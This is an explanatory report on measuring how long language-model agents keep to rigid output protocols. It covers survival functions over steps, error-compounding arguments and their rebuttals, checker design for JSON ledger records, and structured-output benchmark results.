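# Measuring how long language model agents keep to rigid formal protocols

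## What a rigid protocol is, and why per-step accuracy is not enough

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that acts on the results of its own output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* briefly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLM stands for large language model). A tool is an outside program, such as a database or a calculator. The model writes a request, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The text in front of the model at any moment is its context, which holds the instructions, the tool descriptions, and the earlier outputs and results. The agent has no other information except what the model retains from training.

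A request to a tool has to be exact. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting models to outside programs, gives the example of a weather tool named `get_weather`. Its input schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts, has one required argument, `location`, which must be a text string. The model calls the tool by producing the name and the argument in JSON, a text format of named fields and their values. If it gets the name slightly wrong, the server returns an error.

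In this report, a protocol is a set of program-checkable rules for what an agent may output at each step. Examples are the rules for a valid tool call, a legal chess move in standard notation, or a correctly formed database entry. Measuring how long an agent keeps to such rules draws on survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. Here, the event is the agent's first broken rule, and time is measured in steps.

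### A ledger as the running example

Suppose an agent keeps a small club's cash ledger, which has an opening balance of 500. On each turn the agent receives one transaction and must append one JSON record with exactly three fields: a number, an amount and a balance. The numbers must run 1, 2, 3 and so on without a gap or a repeat. The amount must match the transaction, and the balance must equal the opening balance plus every amount so far.

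| Transaction | Record that the agent appends | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40 paid out | `{"number": 1, "amount": -40, "balance": 460}` | complies |
| 125 received | `{"number": 2, "amount": 125, "balance": 585}` | complies |
| 85 paid out | `{"number": 3, "amount": -85, "balance": 510}` | violation: the balance should be 500 |

Each record is one step, meaning one output that the protocol requires and that a program, the checker, judges for compliance. Notes the agent writes to itself between records are not steps. A violation is a step that the checker rejects under rules fixed before the run.

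The third record is valid JSON, with the right fields and numbers where they belong, so a schema alone would accept it. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft of the standard language for describing JSON data, requires the verdict to depend only on the schema and the input itself, which rules out considering earlier records. In *Understanding JSON Schema*, Droettboom (2023) expects any sufficiently complex format to need two checks, one of structure against the schema and one of meaning, probably written in a general-purpose programming language. The ledger needs both. In a runnable example from the Agentic AI Foundation, software likewise validates the arguments of each call against a schema before the ledger code runs, and the ledger never records an illegal transfer.

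The ledger is a toy example, but many real tasks also require an agent to carry information forward correctly from step to step. Under the Model Context Protocol, for instance, a server cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next, so a shopping tool has to return a basket identifier, and the model has to copy it into every later call.

If the agent correctly adds the next amount to its wrong balance of 510, a checker could either accept or reject record 4. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task much like the ledger, in which a model keeps a running sum. Its "step accuracy" counts an update as correct if it follows properly from the previous state, even when that state was wrong, so record 4 would comply. A checker that recomputes the balance from the opening 500 rejects record 4 and every later record until the agent corrects the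 balance. Either rule is defensible, and the ledger here uses the stricter one. The choice changes the number of violations, sometimes by a lot, but not the step at which the first one occurs, because the agent's balance and the true balance are the same until then.

### Steps, episodes and survival

An episode is one continuous run of an agent under a protocol. It starts at the first step and ends at completion, at a cut-off such as a step limit, or at a violation if the operator has chosen to stop there. Per-step accuracy is the share of all steps that comply, pooled over episodes. If the checker rejects 100 of an agent's 10,000 records, the agent's per-step accuracy is 99%. The figure is easy to compute and compare, but pooling discards which episode each violation came from and how far into that episode it occurred.

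Survival analysis keeps both, at least for the first violation. Let T be the step at which an episode has its first violation. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, in other words that the episode has had no violation through step t. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the first violation comes at step t, given that none came before. Wiegrebe, Kopper and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis*, give the relation between the two when time comes in whole steps:

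S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)), or ∏ (1 − h(i)) for i from 1 to t.

To be clean through step t, an episode must pass every step up to t without a violation, and each factor is the chance of passing one step given that all earlier steps were clean. Suppose 100 episodes start, four have their first violation at step 1, and six have theirs at step 2. Then h(1) is 4/100, or 0.04. Only 96 episodes can still have a first violation at step 2, so h(2) is 6/96, or 0.0625. The product 0.96 × 0.9375 is 0.90, which matches the 90 episodes that remain clean.

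This product holds even if the steps depend on each other and the hazard changes from step to step. The hazard may rise as the context fills up, or fall once the agent has settled into the format. The product reduces to the familiar survival probability p^t, where p is the per-step success rate, only when the hazard is constant.

Some episodes end before any violation has occurred, for example because the agent reaches the step limit or the network fails at step 40. Statisticians call this censoring. If an episode runs for 100 steps without a violation, we know only that T is above 100. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) warns that excluding or ignoring such observations can bias the results. An analyst who averages T over only the episodes with a violation leaves out the best runs, and recording the clean runs as violations at step 100 adds failures that never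 happened. Estimating S(t) properly from logs with censored runs takes a slightly more complex method, which counts each episode for as long as it was observed.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, apply these definitions to agents almost unchanged. They define T as the first step at which an agent gives in to a temptation, and they treat a run that reaches the step limit as censored. They object that the usual practice of reporting final success rates can obscure when failures emerge. Per-step accuracy has the same defect and also conceals how many runs failed.

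### Three agents with 99% accuracy

Three agents, A, B and C, each keep 100 ledgers of 100 records. The operator logs violations but lets every episode run to the end, so the checker judges 10,000 steps per agent. Each agent makes 100 violations, so each has a per-step accuracy of 99%.

Agent A makes isolated violations, such as omitting a field or repeating a number, and then writes correct records again. The chance of a violation is 1% at every step, regardless of what happened before. Of its 100 episodes, about 37 have no violations, 37 have exactly one, 18 have two, and 8 have three or more.

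Agent B keeps 95 ledgers without a violation. In each of the other five, it gets a sum wrong, and the balance stays wrong for twenty records, until the agent corrects it or runs out of steps. In this example, the wrong records are steps 1 to 20 in one of these episodes, steps 21 to 40 in another, and so on up to steps 81 to 100.

Agent C follows the protocol exactly for the first 99 steps of every episode. At step 100 it adds a polite closing remark after the record, so the output is no longer valid JSON.

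| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step accuracy | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| S(50) | 61% | 97% | 100% |
| S(99) | 37% | 95% | 100% |
| S(100), the share of clean episodes | 37% | 95% | 0% |
| Hazard | 0.01 at every step | about 0.01 at steps 1, 21, 41, 61 and 81, otherwise 0 | 0 through step 99, then 1 |
| Step at which survival falls to 50% or below | 69 | not reached by step 100 | 100 |

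The last row gives the horizon length, which is the number of steps at which survival falls to a stated level, here 50%. The horizon is 69 steps for A, and 100 steps are too few to find it for B. For C it is 100 steps, although C's record was still perfect at step 99.

Computing accuracy separately for each step number distinguishes agent C, whose accuracy is 100% at each of the first 99 steps and zero at the last, but it does not separate A from B. At any given step number, exactly one of B's 100 episodes is in its bad stretch, so B's accuracy is 99% at every step. A's expected accuracy is also 99% at every step. The two agents differ in how their violations group into episodes, and averaging across episodes removes that information.

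B's per-step accuracy also depends on conventions unrelated to the agent's behavior. If the operator had stopped each episode at the first violation, the checker would have judged 9,705 of B's steps and rejected five, for an accuracy of 99.95%. If the runs continue but the checker uses the lenient rule, which accepts any balance that follows from the previous record, B has nine violations and an accuracy of 99.91%. Five of those violations occur where an error enters and four where the agent abruptly corrects one (it never corrects the fifth). S(100) is 95% in all of these cases.

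However, the survival function ignores everything after the first violation. An agent that breaks the protocol once at step 30 and then follows it perfectly has the same T as one that breaks it at step 30 and writes nonsense for the remaining 70 steps.

### When the first violation matters, and when the total does

Whether that blind spot is tolerable depends on what a violation does to the work.

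Sometimes the first error ends the run. Suppose a strict parser reads the ledger into the club's accounts and halts at the first record it cannot accept. Agent A then gets 63 records per ledger into the accounts on average, B gets 97 and C gets 99. In a game where an illegal move means forfeit, one illegal move loses the game, however good the moves before or after it. A corrupted record can be just as bad without stopping anything. If the treasurer pays bills based on a wrong balance, the harm starts at that record and spreads to whatever builds on it.

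Even among these cases, the ranking of the agents varies. With the halting parser, C ranks first. An auditor who requires completely clean ledgers would accept 95 from B, 37 from A and none from C. If the club's ledgers never exceed 99 transactions, C makes no errors. The whole survival curve is enough to compare the agents in each case, but someone must first decide which case matters.

The total number of violations matters more when each one does about the same harm and doesn't affect later steps. If an agent fills in unrelated forms and a clerk corrects each bad one in a minute, the clerk's total time depends on the number of violations, not on where the first one occurred. Statisticians treat this as a separate kind of problem, and Wiegrebe and colleagues distinguish the usual single event from recurrent events, such as sports injuries, which the same person can suffer repeatedly. Per-step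 accuracy is a reasonable summary here because it is the violation count in another form. But if the clerk spends most of the time opening a file and finding the place, the relevant number is how many files have at least one violation: about 63 for A, 5 for B and 100 for C.

Tool use often falls in this second group, by design. The Model Context Protocol separates malformed requests, which a model is less likely to be able to fix, from errors such as a date in the wrong format. It recommends passing the latter back to the model so that it can try again. According to Model Context Protocol's *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a model with the error message in its context can correct itself and finish the task without human help. In such a system, a first violation may add just one extra call.

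It would also change the example, where Agent B made twenty violations in each bad ledger because nobody told it about the first. If the software rejected the first wrong balance immediately, many of the other nineteen violations might never happen, while A's isolated slips would still need about one correction each. Two agents with equal totals without feedback can therefore have quite different totals with it.

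## The argument that small errors compound

Operators often know an agent's per-step accuracy and little else about how it behaves over a long run. They usually estimate its chance of completing a run without a violation by raising that accuracy to the power of the number of steps. If an agent gets 99% of its records right, this method gives a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance that it will write 100 records without a violation. That was correct for agent A in the ledger example, but the true figure was 95% for agent B and zero for agent C.

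The shortcut has three premises:

- Constant risk: every step succeeds with the same probability p.
- Independence: the outcome of one step does not change the chances at any other.
- No repair: once a step has gone wrong, nothing the agent does later can save the run.

If each step has the same probability p of being free of violations, independently of the other steps, then the probability of t steps without a violation is p^t. This holds even if the agent can recover from violations. The no-repair premise, that a single violation ruins the task, is needed only when p^t is interpreted as the probability that the whole task succeeds.

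The result also depends on which p goes into the formula. Agent B's 99% accuracy counts every wrong record in its five bad stretches, but a clean run depends only on whether a first violation occurs. When each episode is stopped at its first violation, B's accuracy is 99.95%, and the formula gives the correct rate of clean runs, 0.9995^100, or about 95%. No value of p makes the formula work for agent C, because all of its risk is at step 100.

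### Where the argument comes from

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the argument famous in 2023. He applied it to autoregressive language models, which produce one token at a time, each conditioned on the ones before. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so that an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His proposed redesign was a system that plans its answer before putting it into words. LeCun (2024) showed the same slide eight months later in a Harvard lecture, also called *Objective-Driven AI*.

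One of the slide's unstated premises is that errors are independent. In an interview, LeCun called this "a very strong assumption" before restating the exponential conclusion (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

LeCun's argument applies an error rate to each token, and a step in a protocol usually takes many tokens. If a ledger record takes 20 tokens and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the record complies 98% of the time. The argument also relies on a "set of correct answers", which is a vague idea for an essay, where an odd word choice often does no harm. A participant in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly objected that text can stray from what the model saw in training and still be coherent and true. This objection is much weaker for a rigid protocol, where the checker defines exactly which outputs are correct, so the argument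 suits the ledger better than ordinary prose.

An older version of the argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded choices. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's choices affect the situations it meets next. A learner that steers slightly off the road meets a view that was in no demonstration, and it has no example of how to get back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that if the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each step costs at most 1, then its expected extra cost over n steps is at most n²ε.

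*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation of how errors compound over n steps. If the learner has a constant probability ε of erring at each step until its first mistake, that mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner never recovers, it gets that step and every later one wrong, which is n − t + 1 steps. Multiplying this probability by the number of wrong steps and summing over t gives an expected number of mistakes of at most n²ε, and never more than n.

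With ε at 0.1%, a learner that never recovers from its first mistake averages 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step episode, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. A learner that recovered right after each mistake would average 0.1 and 0.2. The first learner's per-step accuracy drops from 95.1% to 90.6% between the two lengths, even though its chance of making a first mistake at any given step stays at 0.1%.

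Some problems reach the quadratic bound, but Ross and colleagues later proved that the total error grows only in proportion to n under two conditions. The learner must be accurate in the situations it gets itself into, and the expert must be able to recover from any single mistake within a few steps. To meet the first condition, they had the expert label the situations that the learner reached.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed training on recorded demonstrations, without an expert to consult, using the logarithmic loss, the standard training objective for language models. They proved that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, the learner's shortfall grows at most linearly with episode length when the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. Quadratic growth can still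 occur when the expert's choices are partly random. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with episode length when total reward was put on a common scale. Their text-generation results mostly agreed, though less cleanly.

### How far a given accuracy reaches

To turn p^t into a horizon, set it equal to the survival level s that the operator wants and solve for t. Taking logarithms gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so

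H_s = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success per step, p | 95% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | under 1 step | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 5 | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 51 | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 513 | 2,231 | 6,931 |

The table rounds to the nearest step. Sinha and colleagues round up, so their 80% horizon at 99% accuracy is 23 steps, the first step at which survival is below 80%.

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. At any accuracy, requiring 95% reliability instead of 50% cuts the horizon to about 7% of its length.

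LeCun read the formula as a reason for pessimism, and Sinha and colleagues turned it around. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a gain of less than one percentage point, but it takes the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. They also worked out what per-step accuracy an agent would need for its horizon to keep doubling. By their formula, horizons of 32, 64 and 128 steps need accuracies of 97.9%, 98.9% and 99.5%. A benchmark of single steps would show progress petering out while the length of a clean run doubled every time. They connect this to an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the 50% horizon on software tasks has doubled about every seven months. (METR measures its horizon in the time a human would need, not in steps.)

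The same steepness makes predictions sensitive to small errors in estimating p. An evaluator who estimates p at 99.5% when it is 99% will predict a horizon of 138 steps instead of 69. Sinha and colleagues present the formula only as an illustration, and in their experiments per-step accuracy fell as the run went on.

### If the agent can repair its errors

LeCun's slide refers to *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of how language models fail at multi-step problems such as long multiplication. Its mathematics actually allows for repair. Suppose a correct running result goes wrong at the next step with probability ε, and a wrong one comes right with probability c. The share of runs that are correct at step t is then

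s(t) = (1 − ε) × s(t−1) + c × (1 − s(t−1)).

This share levels off at c/(c + ε), where as many runs recover as go wrong at each step. If ε is 1% and c is 9%, it settles at 90%, however long the runs get. If c is zero, it falls to zero, as p^t does. *Faith and Fate* assumes that c is far smaller than ε, because in multiplication a wrong intermediate value leads to the right answer only by luck. An agent that can reread its ledger, or that receives an error message, has better ways to recover.

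Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra of p^t but asks whether it describes the systems people run. Miranda proposes to test this by fitting both models to curves of success against length, using systems with a strict checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The post has no results yet.

Agents may fail to repair an error even when they are able to. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures probably understate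 how often agents repair errors, because runs repaired in time would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Another limitation is that a language model did the annotation. Still, the runs show that agents often fail to correct an error even when their context contains evidence against it.

Retrying each step until a checker accepts the result helps, up to a point. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of loop. Allowing more retries makes the agent less likely to run out of attempts, but the checker can still accept wrong results, and those errors compound. If 1% of accepted results are wrong and nothing later corrects them, a 100-step run is fully correct 37% of the time, even with unlimited retries. To guarantee 90%, the share of accepted results that are wrong would have to be below about 0.1%. That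 share can be zero for rules that a program can check completely, such as the ledger's.

Someone might also tolerate a few errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if it lies within a set distance of a correct one. If the club accepts up to two violations per ledger, 92% of agent A's ledgers pass instead of 37%. But a fixed allowance only postpones the decline, and with the same allowance at 500 records per ledger, 12% would pass.

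### If a few hard steps carry the risk

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, wrote the most direct published rebuttal of LeCun. They argue that a small share of "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carries most of the risk, while the rest become easier to predict as context builds up. With k key tokens among n, their model is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

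where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much smaller rate on the others. If e_non is negligible, everything depends on how k grows with n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, far more slowly than an exponential. If k grows like the square root of n, the decline lies in between. If k stops growing, so does the risk.

Concentrating the risk in a few steps does not help by itself, though. In a run of 1,000 steps where ten hard steps each fail 5% of the time and the others never fail, the chance of finishing without a failure is 0.95^10, or 60%. If the same total risk is spread evenly, at 0.05% per step, the chance is 61%. Concentration helps only if the number of hard steps, k, grows more slowly than the length of the run, n, and the paper's evidence for this is weak. Its main measurement is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant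 context. If that share stayed at 9% in longer texts, k would grow in direct proportion to n, and the chance of success would still decay exponentially, but at a slower rate. Arbuzov and colleagues offer slower growth in k as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

The designer of a formal protocol can often count its hard steps. Every record in the ledger requires an addition, so a ledger twice as long gives the agent twice as many chances to get one wrong. A protocol with one difficult setup step followed by routine entries would fit the optimistic case much better.

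### If steps depend on each other, or the risk changes

The conclusion does not necessarily change if the steps are not independent, although independence is the premise that critics attack most easily. Liu and colleagues prove their reliability bound without it, assuming only a minimum chance of success at each step, given that everything so far is correct. The same reasoning also gives an upper bound on reliability. If the hazard (the chance of an error at a step, given none so far) never falls below some fixed e, the chance of getting through t steps without error is at most (1 − e)^t, however the steps depend on each other. Reliability avoids exponential decline only if the hazard keeps falling toward zero.

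This can happen when episodes differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the ledgers are easy, with an error rate of 0.2% per record, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.8%. The average rate is 1%, but 49% of the ledgers are still clean after 100 records and 18% after 500. If every ledger had a 1% rate, those figures would be 37% and 0.7%. Almost all of the ledgers still clean after 500 records are easy ones, though no ledger's error rate has changed.

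Risk can also build up within a task. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models from 2025 on eight tasks with exactly specified answers, including list reversal, arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They used about 200,000 prompts and found that the formula (1 − r)^length fitted poorly. Their explanation is that small inaccuracies in the model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of the context, add up with length and cause a wrong token once they cross a threshold. The formula they derive has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 and a task of length c, it reduces to

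accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²)).

Here is that curve beside p^t, with both set to 50% at 69 steps:

| Length | p^t with p = 99% | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 35 | 70% | 93% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 138 | 25% | 16% |
| 690 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The new curve stays near 100% for longer, drops faster, and then has a longer tail. It fitted most of the tasks well, but with systematic deviations, and it failed completely on one. Raju and Netrapalli also measured accuracy on separate tasks of different lengths, not survival within a single run. These two measures agree only if the first 22 steps of a long task are as hard as a complete 22-step task. By their account, the first 22 steps of the long task may be harder, because a longer input adds noise from the start.

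### What each failed premise would look like in run logs

| What is true of the agent | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| All three premises hold | A plot of ln S(t) against t is a straight line, and the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon |
| It repairs errors | The share of episodes with a correct balance at step t levels off while S(t) keeps falling |
| A few hard steps carry the risk | First violations pile up at certain step numbers or record types, and S(t) falls in stairs |
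| Some episodes are riskier than others | Violations bunch in a few episodes, and the line of ln S(t) flattens |
| Each step gets riskier as the run goes on | The hazard rises, and the line bends downward |

The operator can observe repair only if episodes continue after the first violation. A flattening line can mean that the ledgers differ in difficulty, or that the agent becomes more reliable as it settles into the format. Running the same ledgers several times helps separate these explanations, because if the same ones keep failing early, the ledgers differ in difficulty. If hard steps fall at different positions in different episodes, the stairs blur into a smooth curve, and the operator has to sort violations by type of record instead of by step number to find them.

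Success rates at a single length cannot distinguish between any of these. An evaluator who tested only 69-step tasks would see 50% success under either curve in the earlier comparison. If she then picked the wrong curve, her prediction for 22-step tasks would be off by 20 percentage points.

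## Writing the protocol and the program that checks it

In the ledger examples so far, we took the checker's verdicts as given. But choices about how the checker parses outputs can change a score by tens of percentage points without any change in the agent.

### Four levels of compliance

A ledger record can fail in four ways, and each takes a different test to catch.

1. **It parses.** A JSON parser can read the output.
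2. **It fits the schema.** The record has exactly the fields `number`, `amount` and `balance`, and each holds an integer.
3. **It is legal in the current state.** Given the records so far, this could be the next one. Its number is one higher than the last, and its balance equals the last balance plus its own amount.
4. **Its values are right.** The amount matches the transaction that the agent received.

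Suppose the ledger holds two correct records, the balance stands at 585, and the next transaction is 85 paid out.

| Output | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| `{"number": 3, "amount": -85, "balance": 500` | nothing | parsing: the closing brace is missing |
| `{"number": 3, "amount": "-85", "balance": 500}` | parsing | schema: the amount is text |
| `{"number": 2, "amount": -85, "balance": 500}` | parsing, schema | state: the ledger already has a record 2 |
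| `{"number": 3, "amount": -58, "balance": 527}` | parsing, schema, state | values: the agent swapped two digits |
| `{"number": 3, "amount": -85, "balance": 500}` | all four | nothing |

The record with the swapped digits is the hardest to catch. Its number is correct and its sum works out, since 585 − 58 is 527, so nobody could find the mistake by reading the ledger alone. The checker has to see the transaction as well. (The faulty record in the report's first example, with a balance of 510, fails at the state level, because 585 − 85 is not 510.)

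Each level needs more information than the one before. A parser needs only the text, and a schema validator needs the text and the schema. A state check also needs the history of the episode, and a value check needs a correct answer from outside the episode. Some protocols have rules only at the lower levels. Chess requires only that moves be legal, so a legal blunder complies. The ledger's rules cover all four levels, which is possible only because a program can compute the right record for every transaction.

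An output can be perfectly formatted and still break a rule about how its fields relate to each other. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, asked a model to predict how human raters would spread their judgments over a set of classes, with weights that add up to 1. All of its outputs complied when there were two classes, but 86.2% did when there were eleven. The JSON was correct, but the weights often didn't add up to 1. JSON Schema has no keyword for a sum, so a separate program has to do this check. Its author must also choose a tolerance in advance, because three weights of 0.33, for example, add up to 0.99.

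### Choices to settle before the first run

A strict parser accepts an output only if the whole text is one valid record. A repairing parser first tries to fix the text, for example by removing remarks, adding a missing brace or converting the string "60" to the number 60.

The difference matters because models often put extra text around good data. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to turn five fictional doctors' notes into JSON. Two of the models consistently put a code fence (the lines of backticks that set off code in a chat window) around the JSON, and another did so occasionally. Some added helpful remarks, and one left out commas in two of its answers. Only one model returned the bare, correct format every time. The test was very small, but failures like these are common.

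Under a strict parser, a model that always adds a fence violates the protocol at step 1 of every episode. S(1) is then zero, so the survival curve can't show whether the model can keep a ledger.

Repair has its own risk, because the parser may pick the wrong part of the text as the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, saved one model's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored them with three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave 90.4% accuracy, and taking the number after an agreed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.6% because it sometimes picked up an intermediate result. The same problem arises with a ledger parser when an agent writes a record and then rewrites it to correct a mistake. Taking the first record means scoring a draft, while taking the last means giving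 credit for a correction that the club's accounting software might never read.

Benchmarks differ in how strictly they score format errors. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) gives partial credit for the text "42" where the number 42 belongs. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for any value in an output that breaks the schema. A checker should be as strict as the software that will eventually read the output, so if that software strips code fences, the checker should too. Researchers should also name the exact parser they use, because even ordinary parsers differ. Python's standard JSON reader accepts the value NaN ("not a number"), which the JSON standard forbids, and if a record has two fields with the same name, it silently keeps the second.

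A length limit can also cut off an output before it finishes. Verma ran the same model on the same mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model scored 93.2%. With 256 tokens, 59% of the answers hit the limit and the score fell to 51.6%. With eight tokens, it was 0.08%. In a long episode, a tight limit could make the hazard seem to rise even though the agent's bookkeeping is as good as before. This would happen if the agent's notes got longer as the ledger grew and started to hit the limit late in the run.

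Here is one workable set of rules for such cases:

| Event | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The output exceeds a length limit stated in the protocol | violation | keeping to the limit is one of the rules |
| The output hits a limit that the operator set too low | discard all runs, raise the limit, start again | the limit caused the failure |
| The agent repeats itself until it hits any limit | violation | more room would not help |
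| The server fails before producing any output | send the same request again | there is nothing to judge |
| The connection drops partway through an output | end the observation there | a new request would give the agent a second try |
| The agent takes too long | violation if the protocol sets a deadline, otherwise end the observation | the wait may come from the agent or from the server |

Ending the observation means treating the episode as censored, which is safe only if the interruption is unrelated to the risk of a violation. A timeout may be related to that risk, because slow outputs tend to be long. If long outputs also go wrong more often, censoring them removes some of the worst steps and makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

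Some failures come from a mismatch between the model and the software around it. One model that Hartnett and colleagues tested returned nothing once they switched on the server's structured output setting. Verma excluded a model from a comparison of tool calls because it scored only about 20% on validity, having written the calls in its own format, which the parser could not read. Both problems would look like catastrophic violations at step 1. Reading a few dozen raw outputs before the main run is enough to catch them.

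### One log, two violation counts

The following table shows six steps of one episode under two sets of rules. The strict set accepts only a bare, correct record in the first reply. The repairing set removes code fences and remarks, converts text to numbers, and resends a request after a server error. Both sets compute the expected record from the list of transactions, so a rejection at one step does not affect the verdict at the next.

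| Step | Transaction | What came back | Strict | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 paid out | the correct record | complies | complies |
| 2 | 125 received | the correct record inside a code fence | violation | complies |
| 3 | 85 paid out | a server error, then the correct record on a second request | violation | complies |
| 4 | 60 received | the correct record, but with the amount as text | violation | complies |
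| 5 | 30 paid out | the correct record and a polite remark | violation | complies |
| 6 | 200 received | amount 20, balance 550 | violation | violation |

The strict rules give five violations, the first at step 2, and a per-step accuracy of 17%. The repairing rules give one violation, at step 6, and an accuracy of 83%. The strict rules are reasonable for a pipeline with no clean-up code, except at step 3, where they count a server fault as a violation by the agent.

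An operator who keeps the raw text can apply both sets afterwards and draw a separate survival curve for each of the four levels. This works only if the verdicts did not affect the run. If the software stopped the episode at the first violation or sent the agent an error message, the run would have continued differently under the other rules, and rescoring cannot recover that continuation.

### Mistakes in the checker

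A checker that wrongly rejects correct records can ruin a long measurement, because its errors compound just as an agent's do. If it rejects one correct record in a thousand, at random, a perfect agent would get through 500 steps without a recorded violation only 61% of the time. If it rejects one in a hundred, the agent would do so only 0.7% of the time.

Error rates of that size are realistic. Singh and colleagues wrote and reviewed their reference answers by hand and used a language model for a second review, yet they still estimated from samples that about 3% of the text answers contained errors. That rate is tolerable on a benchmark of separate questions, but in episodes of 100 steps it would leave a perfect agent with a 5% survival rate.

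Hoang (2026) is unusually frank about such problems in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*. The study compares two versions of a travel agent. In one group of dialogues, the version Hoang expected to do better scored 52%, while the other scored 59%. Hoang traced this result to three defects in the test. Once these were corrected, the scores were 100% and 48%, respectively. A later audit found the opposite error: the metric could pass a table that had the right number of rows but the wrong rows. Rescoring left the comparison essentially unchanged.

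A formal protocol makes it fairly easy to look for both kinds of checker error. An ordinary program that keeps the ledger correctly can take the agent's place for a few thousand steps, and any violation the checker reports in that run is a false alarm. The operator can then plant known errors, at least one for each level, and confirm that the checker catches them all.

### What structured output benchmarks measure

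Several benchmarks test whether language models can produce output in an exact format. They differ mainly in which levels they check.

Some benchmarks mainly test format. Singh and colleagues report that JSONSchemaBench uses about 10,000 real-world schemas to test six systems that force a model's output to fit a schema. It measures how many schemas each system can handle and how efficiently, and does not focus on whether the content is right. StructEval covers 18 formats and 44 types of task, and o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 75.58 on it.

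*Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (Masciari, Orlando and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON, XML and YAML with TOON, a newer format designed to use fewer tokens, on the StructEval tasks in which a model writes structured data from a description. Its correctness score combines whether the output loads with the share of required elements it contains. TOON outputs were much shorter but less often correct, and the gap was smaller for larger models. The models had no native knowledge of TOON, so the prompt had to explain its rules. A newly invented compact notation for a protocol would probably cause a similar loss of correctness, at least with smaller models.

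LLMStructBench also checks values. It has 995 test messages across five office scenarios, such as sick leave and equipment loans, each with a schema and a correct JSON object. Tenckhoff and colleagues tested 22 models with five prompting methods, some of which also had the server enforce JSON. Half of the final score depends on individual fields and half on whole documents. Prompting method mattered more than model size. The methods that got weaker models to produce valid structure also increased the number of wrong values.

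The Structured Output Benchmark measures that gap most directly. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a reference. The sources were 5,000 text records, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings. The models received the documents and recordings as transcripts, so the test did not depend on how well they see or hear. These are the results for the model with the best value accuracy on each kind of source:

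| Source | Best value accuracy | Same model, valid against the schema | Same model, entire record right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| Images | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 99.5% | 11.3% |
| Audio | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.0% | at most 0.9% |

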